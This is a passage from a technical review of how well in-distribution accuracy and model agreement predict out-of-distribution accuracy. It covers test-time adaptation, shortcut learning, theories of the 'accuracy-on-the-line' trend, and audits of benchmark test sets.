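Changing the models can also make the lines straighter. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using unlabelled test data, for example by recomputing the averages and variances its layers use to rescale their inputs. Kim, Sun and colleagues tested seven such methods on nine shifts in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023). On Camelyon17, a method called TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement, and ALine-D's error fell from 13.46 points to 2.27. The error before adaptation is more than twice the 5.47 points that Baek and colleagues reported for the same shift, so the result depends heavily on which models are in the pool.

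Adaptation can improve the linear fit even when a large gap between ID and OOD accuracy remains. On ImageNet images with one kind of artificial noise, adapted models still lost about 40 points of accuracy but lay close to a line. Kim, Sun and colleagues traced the effect to the models' internal features. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the cosine similarity between the average features of each class on ID and OOD data was 0.69 before adaptation and 0.99 after it. The features then differed mainly in scale, and theory predicts a straight accuracy line under that condition.

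Adaptation helped little on iWildCam, where ALine-D's error was 2.82 points before adaptation and 2.96 after TENT. A method that adjusted only the final classifier also left the agreement trend weak on noisy CIFAR-10 images. None of the nine shifts was designed to reverse a shortcut. Rescaling may remove a difference in staining between hospitals, but it would probably not stop a classifier from relying on the background if the test set had the usual mix of backgrounds but paired them with the wrong animals. The forecast also applies only to the adapted model, not to the original.

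### Models that share a shortcut

Two classifiers that call any animal on sand a camel will agree about a cow in the desert, and both will be wrong. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied how such shared errors affect forecasts based on agreement. They trained 500 networks on each of six datasets, one for each combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In three of the datasets, the background or a similar attribute predicted the label. For example, one had 88% of its cats indoors and 88% of its dogs outdoors. The other three included a rare kind of image, such as cartoons among photographs, but the kind of image did not predict the label.

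Liang and colleagues divided each test set into a majority and a minority subpopulation, such as indoor and outdoor pictures, and plotted models' accuracy on one against their accuracy on the other. The points formed a narrow curve they call a moon shape. In the datasets with a shortcut, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose over part of the curve, and beyond that part both rose together. ID accuracy weights the two subpopulations by their shares of the training data and OOD accuracy weights them equally, so the relation between ID and OOD accuracy was also curved.

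The probit transform straightened the relation between the subpopulations in the datasets without a shortcut, but the relation stayed curved in those with one. The curve persisted across architectures and training lengths, in networks trained from scratch, and under three training methods intended to improve robustness.

A controlled experiment supports the view that the shortcut causes the bend. Liang and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of aeroplanes, birds, cars and horses by whether they show something that moves by air or on land. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 per class, and contained 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. They changed only how strongly being a vehicle predicted the class. The relation became more curved as this link grew stronger.

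They then compared agreement with accuracy. Without a shortcut, the two trends almost coincided, as Baek and colleagues had found. With a shortcut, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so a forecast based on agreement would systematically overestimate OOD accuracy. They attribute this to models that rely on the same cue making the same mistakes. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not measure each model's reliance on the cue. Their minority subpopulations also contain both classes, so these subpopulations differ from the groups where the shortcut misleads. The overestimate would probably be larger on those groups.

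### Whether the linearity check would catch it

The method's only safeguard against a bad forecast is to check that the agreement line is straight, and this check gives limited protection here. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, agreement was also curved, so plotting a wide range of models might reveal the problem. But R² is poor at detecting smooth curves. A straight line fitted to y = x² has an R² of 0.94 for x between 0 and 1, and 0.99 for x between 0.5 and 1, so a pool of fairly similar models could easily pass a threshold of 0.95 despite a curved relationship.

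The check can also fail when there is no curve at all. Take the cow and camel calculation again, with models that all go by the background on the same half of the photographs and by the animal's shape on the rest. Suppose that their mistakes about shape are independent. Two models with core accuracies c and c′ then agree on a fraction

0.5 + 0.5 × [c × c′ + (1 − c) × (1 − c′)]

of photographs. The formula does not depend on how often the background is misleading, so agreement is the same on ID data and under the reversed shift. Every pair lies exactly on the diagonal, R² is 1, and both ALine methods predict no loss of accuracy. For the large model in the earlier table, with c = 0.9, they would forecast 92.5% under the reversed shift. Its true accuracy there is 47.5%.

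The result depends on the models using the background on the same photographs. If each model used it on its own random half, agreement between two models with c = 0.9 would fall from 88.5% on ID data to 52.5% under the reversed shift, and much of the loss would be visible in the agreement. Real models probably lie between these cases, since most of them will rely more on the background when the animal is blurred or half-hidden.

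Tasks with only two classes have a further problem, because two models that are both wrong on an example always give the same answer. If two models are each right on 5% of a test set, they must agree on at least 90% of it.

The check should therefore work when models differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, because these differences scatter the points. This may be what happens on Camelyon17. The check can miss a shortcut that all the models rely on equally, and equal reliance seems likely when the models are trained with the same recipe on the same data.

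*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real datasets. It tested ten ways to predict OOD accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across models. For the three datasets built around shortcuts, the OOD test set was a single group on which models usually do worst, such as water birds on land. The table gives some of the results for the agreement method.

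| OOD data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.991 |
| NICO++, objects on new backgrounds | 0.932 |
| FMoW | 0.859 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.473 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 |

The agreement method still worked on NICO++, where only the backgrounds were new. It did badly on all three shortcut datasets, and on CheXpert it tended to rank the worse models higher. The other methods were also unreliable. On each of these three datasets, at most one of the ten had a correlation above 0.7. For comparison, the researchers made predictions for one category at a time on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The agreement method's correlations were between 0.68 and 0.92, so testing on a single class does not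 by itself break the method. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key part in the failures. The comparison changes the dataset as well as the shortcut, so it is not conclusive on its own, but it is consistent with the results of Liang and colleagues.

### Newer methods and larger models

Some recent methods also use a model outside the pool. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a foundation model as a second source, on the grounds that a model's own predictions become biased under a shift. For language models, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score one model's answer by how improbable it is under a second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's own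 uncertainty. An outside model helps only if it does not share the shortcut, and the CounterAnimal results suggest that CLIP, an obvious candidate, is also affected by backgrounds.

Finding a model with different errors may become harder as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

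An agreement line may still give the right forecast when models share errors, if those errors are equally common on ID and OOD data. The forecast could be wrong if large models share more errors under a shift than the pilots did, and a line fitted to the pilots' agreement would not show this increase. The studies of language models did not test for it directly.

Agreement can also track accuracy closely on most of a test but be misleading on one part of it. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models could report which way the symbols on eye charts faced. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so on a chart where every symbol faced right, this bias could make both agreement and accuracy high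 even if the models misread the symbols.

A small labelled sample would expose the worst failures. With 100 labelled OOD photographs, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 5 points, small enough to reveal the 45-point overestimate in the cow and camel example. Detecting the 1.4-point difference on FMoW would take several thousand labels. The sample has to include cases where the shortcut misleads. A developer can label it once and use it to check the agreement forecasts for all the pilot models before training the large one.

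## Theories of why the line appears and what breaks it

A line that fits hundreds of models may not fit the next one. Theorists have offered several partial explanations of why ID and OOD accuracy fall on a line, and each depends on assumptions that a larger model could violate.

### A Gaussian model of the shift

Miller and colleagues propose a simple model with two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. In the ID data, the inputs x of each class follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, with mean yμ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes these to

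μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where α, β and γ are positive constants and Δ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. The argument then has three steps:

1. On ID data, y(θ·x) follows a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when this quantity is positive, so Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).
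2. The same calculation with μ′ and σ′ gives Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.
3. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term nearly vanishes and all classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d). If β/(γσ) is 1, the 95% bound is 0.27 in 100 dimensions and 0.009 in 100,000. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in the researchers' simulation, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have about 81.5% OOD accuracy.

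Model size does not appear in these formulas, so a larger model is another θ and stays on the line as long as θ is unrelated to Δ. In the simulation, Miller and colleagues varied the regularisation, the number of training examples and the number of input coordinates the classifiers could use, and the classifiers still fell on the line.

A shortcut breaks the assumption about Δ. If the shift reverses the backgrounds, it moves the data along a direction that trained classifiers give weight to, and the cosine is no longer small. If the cosine is the same for every model, the line moves down but stays straight. If larger models rely more on the background, their cosine is more negative and they fall below a line fitted to smaller models. Adding training data that resemble the shifted data has the opposite effect. In the simulation, adding 50 or 100 such examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered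 ID accuracy.

A change in covariance can also spoil the line. Suppose that the ID inputs have covariance Σ, and that the shift adds independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate. Then

(Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) / Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy))² = 1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ).

This ratio is the same for all classifiers only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, classifiers that depend on low-variance features lose the most accuracy. For example, one feature might have class means of ±1 and variance 1, and another might have class means of ±0.2 and variance 0.01. A classifier using only the high-variance feature has 84.1% ID accuracy, and one using only the low-variance feature has 97.7%. After noise of variance 1 is added to both features, their accuracies fall to 76.0% and 57.9%, so the order reverses. If the shift instead multiplies the whole covariance by a constant, the linear relationship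 still holds. This prediction motivated Miller and colleagues' test of covariance-matched noise on CIFAR-10. A scaling family could violate the assumption if its larger models use fine, low-variance detail that the smaller ones do not.

### Models that succeed on nested sets of examples

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an earlier explanation, which treats both test sets as mixtures of the same two kinds of image in different proportions. If accuracy on one kind is a linear function of accuracy on the other, overall accuracies on the two test sets also form a line. The experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut violates this condition, because accuracies on the majority and minority subpopulations followed a curve when a shortcut was present.

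*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains the line by looking at which examples each model gets right, without assumptions about the shape of the data. It assumes that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the probability that the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. It would be 18% for two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% that made independent errors.

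They also limit how much the shift can change the frequency of each pattern of success. With three models, one such pattern is "the weakest is wrong and the other two are right". If a pattern has probability p on ID data, its OOD probability must lie between (1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂. The ImageNet models satisfied this on ImageNet-V2 with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

If each stronger model gets right everything a weaker one does, plus some extra examples, its OOD advantage is the OOD frequency of those extra examples. If the shift also multiplies the frequency of every such set by a similar factor, OOD gains are roughly proportional to ID gains, and the models fall near a line. For three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, under the ImageNet-V2 limits, the middle model's OOD accuracy must be within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the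 weaker model can be right and the stronger one wrong on up to 5% of examples, the bound widens to 8.4 points. Mania and Sra construct a case with independent errors in which the middle model is 16.3 points off the line.

Nested success alone does not guarantee a line. In another of their examples, models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy succeed on nested sets under both distributions, but their OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%. The shift makes examples that only the weakest model gets wrong four times as common and removes those that only the best model gets right.

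A reversed shortcut could cause a similar failure with no sign of it in the ID data. If the two models in the cow and camel calculation err independently among photographs with helpful backgrounds, and also among those with misleading ones, the small model is right where the large one is wrong on about 5% of ID photographs, which is not unusual for ImageNet. Under the reversed shift this rises fivefold, to about 26%, far more than the limits for ImageNet-V2 allow.

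Mania and Sra's conditions are sufficient for a line but may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10.1, the conditions require δ₂ = 1.7, which gives a poor guarantee, even though the models lie very close to a line. Mania and Sra leave open why models succeed on similar examples, and their theory does not include model size. A developer can check the conditions among pilot models, but not for a large model that has not been trained yet.

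Mania and Sra suggest that the close linear fit on the probit scale may be partly a coincidence. For the ImageNet models, a line on that scale had an R² of 0.998, and two joined straight segments in raw accuracy had an R² of 0.997. The two fits are almost equally good within the range of the data but would give different forecasts beyond it.

### Width in a random-features network

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory that does include model size. It studies a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, using n examples with d input coordinates. The inputs are Gaussian, with one covariance in training and another under the shift, and the target is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Because the outputs are numbers rather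 than classes, disagreement between two networks means the average squared difference between their predictions.

Lee and colleagues let n, d and N grow together in fixed proportions. When N is greater than n and training places no penalty on large weights,

OOD disagreement = a × ID disagreement + b,

where a and b depend on the data and the activation function but not on N. Widening the network therefore moves it along a fixed line. The same holds for prediction error, with the same slope a but possibly a different offset. This supports extrapolation across widths, under three restrictions:

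- With fewer hidden units than training examples, there is no such line.
- With a penalty on large weights, the relation is only approximately linear.
- If the two networks share their random first layer and differ only in their training examples, their disagreement does not follow a line.

A scaling family could violate the first restriction if its small models are too narrow to fit their training data and its large ones are not. The frozen first layer is a bigger limitation, because real networks learn their features, and a larger network may learn different features from a smaller one. The theory also has no input direction that acts as a shortcut, since the researchers draw the true coefficients at random and every direction matters equally on average.

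The different offsets are a problem for forecasts based on agreement. As the hidden layer becomes very wide, two networks trained on the same examples converge to the same predictions, although both can still be wrong. Their disagreement is then zero under either distribution, so it can't be used to estimate how much error the shift adds.

Lee and colleagues also trained random-features networks, with widths from 3,000 to 49,000, on 1,000 real images. Disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17, but prediction error showed no clear line, especially on the last two. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels. Baek and colleagues had reported that agreement becomes erratic when accuracy does. The results from Lee and colleagues are for a much simpler kind of network, but they show that agreement can follow a straight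 line even when errors are unpredictable.

### Label noise and a negative line

The theories so far describe how a line can appear and then weaken. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the line can also slope downwards. They consider a linear classifier whose inputs include a few signal features that determine the label and many nuisance features that are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features. If some training labels are wrong, a classifier that fits every training label has to use nuisance features to memorise the errors, because the signal features cannot account for them.

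Their lower bound concerns an ID example that the classifier puts in the positive class. Let m be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight, and let those weights have sizes between τ and M. The average shift must push against the weights, with a strength γ, and σ measures the random variation in the shift. (Here γ and σ have different meanings from those in the Gaussian model.) C is the largest score that the classifier gives to any positive example, and it must not exceed τγm. The probability that the shift changes the classifier's answer is then at least

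1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)).

With τ = M = 1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 5, the bound is 71% when the classifier uses 40 nuisance features and above 99.99% when it uses 160. Many small weights that barely affect ID accuracy can add up to a large OOD error if the shift pushes against all of them.

In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of training labels flipped, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. With clean labels, both rose. Sanyal and colleagues explain that at a constant noise rate, more data means more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. The noisy-label result conflicts with the survey by Miller and colleagues, in which adding data moved models up the line.

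However, the simulated shift is harsh, because for each trained classifier the researchers pushed every nuisance feature against that classifier's own weight. They also varied the angle between the shift and the direction directly opposite the weights. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy was negative when this angle was below 45 degrees and became more positive towards 90 degrees. A random shift in 300 dimensions would be close to 90 degrees, as in the Gaussian model. The result therefore applies to shifts that oppose what the classifier has learned, such as a reversed shortcut.

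Two image experiments did not tailor the shift to each model. In Coloured MNIST, a network classifies handwritten digits as below five or not, and a digit's colour is a shortcut. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 2,048 units until they fitted every training label. With little label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together across these networks, but with more noise, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

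They also fine-tuned about 400 networks on satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the region of the world matched a particular label, and labels were noisy with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Networks fit every training label | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive but weaker |
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy, with no link between region and label | Not specified | Almost none |

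In this experiment, the negative line appeared only with both the shortcut and the memorised noise. The positive relation with clean labels does not show that the shortcut was harmless, because the OOD images were the ordinary later photographs from FMoW, which did not reverse the link between region and label. Liang and colleagues found a negative relation over part of the accuracy range without adding label noise. The noise rate in the satellite experiment was also far higher than most developers would accept.

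A network's size affects whether it can memorise its training labels. Narrower networks were among those that did not fit every noisy label. A developer could therefore see a positive line among small pilots, then train a larger model that memorises the noise and falls well below the line. Stopping training early or passing through the data only once may avoid the problem, since the model would probably not memorise most of the wrong labels. Training accuracy on examples with deliberately wrong labels would show how close the pilots are to memorising the noise.

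### Which cue a network learns first

The order in which a network learns its cues affects forecasts from short runs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result about this order for a network with one hidden layer. SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights using small batches of examples.

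Each input has d coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label. The third coordinate is a shortcut that equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples, and the remaining coordinates are random. The network could learn the shortcut as a linear function, but XOR requires combining two coordinates.

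Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that helps to predict the label.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but from a push smaller by a factor of about √d, so they remain far behind. By the end of this phase the network answers by the shortcut on almost every example.
3. For most of training, the shortcut weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights hardly grow at all. Examples that the shortcut already gets right contribute very little to further learning. The hidden units also respond so strongly to the shortcut that x₁ and x₂ rarely switch them on or off, which they would have to do to compute XOR.

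LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with enough examples for the same network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The proof holds for a wide range of network widths, so extra width within that range does not help.

The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the shortcut must be almost perfectly reliable. Many real shortcuts are less reliable, and a pretrained model may already have features that make the core cue easy to use. In simulations with a less reliable shortcut, some hidden units learned XOR later in training while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

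### What this means for short runs

For a less reliable shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised network with a single unit. The XOR weight grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when the shortcut is right 90% of the time, 0.09 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes 4.7 times as long to overtake the shortcut at 99% as at 90%, and 32 times as long at 99.9%.

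A forecast from a short run can therefore be in the wrong direction. With a 90% reliable shortcut, ID accuracy would first level off near 90%, while accuracy on the misleading examples fell towards zero. A developer who stopped there might conclude that further training would not help, but both accuracies could later rise towards 100%. A run in which the shortcut permanently suppresses the signal would look much the same at that point. Similarly, if larger models also train for longer, their lower shortcut reliance may come from the extra training and not from their size.

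*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that longer training does not always help. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns in the data that the network learns at different speeds. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λᵢ shrinks as exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and t is time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks on clustered data and find that the largest clusters, which contain the shortcut, have the largest eigenvalues.

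Unlike in the XOR model, a cluster's influence at the end of training depends on how widely its examples are scattered. For cluster k, with share πₖ of the data and a mean of length ‖μₖ‖ at right angles to the other means, the size of the final weight is

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (v + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where v is the average variance within clusters. The table applies this to shortcut clusters that each contain 45% of the data and exceptions that each contain 5%, with means of length 1.

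| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, shortcut relative to exceptions | Final weight, shortcut | Final weight, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 times | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 0.31 | 0.05 |

With tight clusters, the network learns the shortcut much faster, but the weights end up nearly equal, so a short run overstates the final reliance. With scattered clusters, the imbalance remains after training converges. The final weights depend only on the data, so nothing in this theory would make reliance change with network size. In real networks, reliance could still change with size if larger networks learn features that separate the clusters differently.

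Batch size may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on Coloured MNIST and found that they relied mainly on colour early in training and on the digit later. Smaller batches reduced shortcut reliance, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two cues, and it predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut while small random batches favour the core feature. This does not directly contradict the XOR proof, which requires batches large enough to keep random fluctuations small. But if a developer increases batch size along with model size, the pilots could underestimate the large model's reliance on the shortcut. Training a few pilots with the planned batch size, and well beyond the point where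 ID accuracy levels off, would help separate the effects of batch size and training length from the effect of model size.

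## Audits of test sets that hide or reveal shortcut use

In theory, a shortcut can make the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy nonlinear or negative, yet the large surveys mostly found positive linear relationships. Either shortcuts do little harm in those tasks, or the test sets lacked examples where the shortcuts fail. Several groups have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing which models they compare and by examining the test data more closely.

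### Inverse relations that pooling can hide

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, worked mainly with Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found their weakest linear trend. They took ten DenseNet-121 image networks that differed only in their training seed and froze all but the last layer of each. They then retrained that layer, a linear classifier, with ten new seeds and for 1 to 10 passes through the data, which gave 1,000 standard classifiers.

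These classifiers were much alike, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 classifiers to differ from one another. Each group minimised

classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where h is the frozen network's description of an image and the sum runs over all pairs of classifiers i and j. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features most affect classifier i's answer, so the second term penalises classifiers that depend on the same features. With λ = 10, this produced another 24,000 classifiers covering a much wider range of accuracies.

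For nearly all ten networks, the standard classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The number of passes through the data accounted for most of this trend, and the retraining seed mattered little. The effect was small, and on a second unseen hospital the standard classifiers built on any one network differed by only about two points in ID or OOD accuracy. The diverse classifiers extended the downward trend, but at lower ID accuracy their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. This suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then falls as a classifier fits the ID data more closely.

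Teney and colleagues then showed how an ordinary survey could miss this. They kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. The downward trends disappeared because differences between the networks were much larger than the trend within each one. Selecting models by ID accuracy hides the trend in a similar way. One benchmark study tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy, but all the methods scored 98–99% on ID data, a range too narrow to be likely to reveal one.

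The researchers report inverse relations on four of five further datasets, using standard training methods and recording accuracy after every pass. The four cases are not equally strong:

- On abstracts of scientific preprints from different periods, there was a clear trade-off, both within each training method and between methods.
- On Waterbirds, a dataset built around a shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.
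- On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the trade-off was marked for fully fine-tuned language models and minimal when only the last layer was trained.
- On school yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

On the fifth dataset, on hospital readmissions, ID and OOD performance mostly rose together. The results show that inverse relations occur in real data, but Teney and colleagues say their frequency is hard to estimate. Their models also differ mainly in training time and method, so the results do not show that larger models would gain ID performance while losing OOD performance. Teney and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because if most cows in a dataset are on grass, most will still be on grass in a larger sample.

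### When a shift exposes a shortcut

A test set can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if that reliance lowers accuracy on the test set. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a test of robustness to shortcuts misspecified if its shift from the training data doesn't have this effect. Under a well-specified shift, a model that ignores the shortcut is more accurate out of distribution than one that uses every cue available in training.

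*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) illustrates the difference with chest X-rays. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A classifier that looks for the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated. If a second hospital also X-rays most of its patients after treatment, the tube is still a good cue there, so a test on that hospital's images is misspecified even if its scanners are very different.

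*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper with the same lead author, gives the condition as either a reversal of the shortcut or a large enough fall in its signal-to-noise ratio. A small invented example shows how large the fall must be. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, the core feature is the label plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the shortcut is b times the label plus independent noise of the same size. In training b is 1, so the two features are equally useful. A classifier that uses only the core feature is right 84.1% of the time on any test set. One that adds the two features is right with probability Φ((1 + b)/√2).

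| Shortcut strength b in the test data | Accuracy using both cues | Accuracy using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 (uninformative) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The shift is well specified only when b is below about 0.41. If the shortcut loses a fifth of its strength, the classifier that uses it still scores almost six points higher, and a researcher would conclude that using every cue is robust. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports the same contrast in a linear regression simulation. A model using all the features did better than one using only the causal feature when the other features kept their relation to the target, and worse when that relation reversed.

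The example also accounts for trends that rise and then fall. If a classifier gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of w, ID accuracy rises as w grows from 0 to 1, but OOD accuracy rises only until w equals b. If b is 0.5, OOD accuracy rises from 84.1% at w = 0 to 86.8% at w = 0.5, then drops to 85.6% at w = 1. Pilot models with shortcut weights up to 0.5 would lie on a rising curve, and a larger model that used the shortcut more would fall below the extension of that curve.

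### What a strong line says about the test set

If some models gain ID accuracy by relying more on the shortcut, and the shift makes that reliance harmful, their OOD accuracy should fall as their ID accuracy rises. A strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, known as accuracy-on-the-line, therefore conflicts with a well-specified shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal shortcut reliance, and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold.

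Models that all use the shortcut equally form a rising line however harsh the shift is, as the cow and camel calculation showed. A strong line is therefore good evidence of a misspecified test only if the models differ in how heavily they use the shortcut. Teney and colleagues found that earlier surveys lacked this variety.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections for testing OOD performance. Most failed the audit because they showed a strong linear relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Coloured MNIST can pass by design because the experimenters control the link between colour and label. In the version described by *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), colour has a strong positive relation to the label in two domains (+90% and +80%) and a strong negative relation in a third (−90%). Standard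 methods kept high accuracy in the two positive domains but did badly in the third. Adding another positive domain did not close the gap, but adding a −80% domain brought the worst result close to the typical one.

Stanford HAI reports that the audit found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a real dataset. For new test sets, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change which patients a hospital sees and how it treats them. They also recommend preferring benchmarks without a strong line. The absence of a strong line is a useful first filter, but it does not prove that a test set exposes a shortcut. Noisy labels can also produce a negative relation, as Sanyal and colleagues found, and a test set with few independent examples can scatter the points.

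### Searching inside a test set

A test set may also contain some examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and many more where it gives the right one. In the cow and camel calculation, the large model does better than the small one on the mild shift overall, but slightly worse on the photographs with misleading backgrounds.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples without knowing what the shortcut is. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table in which Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies OOD example j correctly and 0 otherwise. It gives each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, so that model i's accuracy on the selected examples is

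Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

For a chosen subset size S, a gradient-based search then looks for the weights that minimise

corr(ID accuracy, selected OOD accuracy) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across models, which ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising line. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset near the chosen size. The search only selects OOD examples, so each model's ID accuracy stays the same.

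The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. They used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and 20% to measure the final correlation. The table shows the largest subset for each dataset whose correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column uses ranks, so a few unusual models affect it less.

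| OOD data | Models | Selected examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from several collections | 4,200 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
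| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
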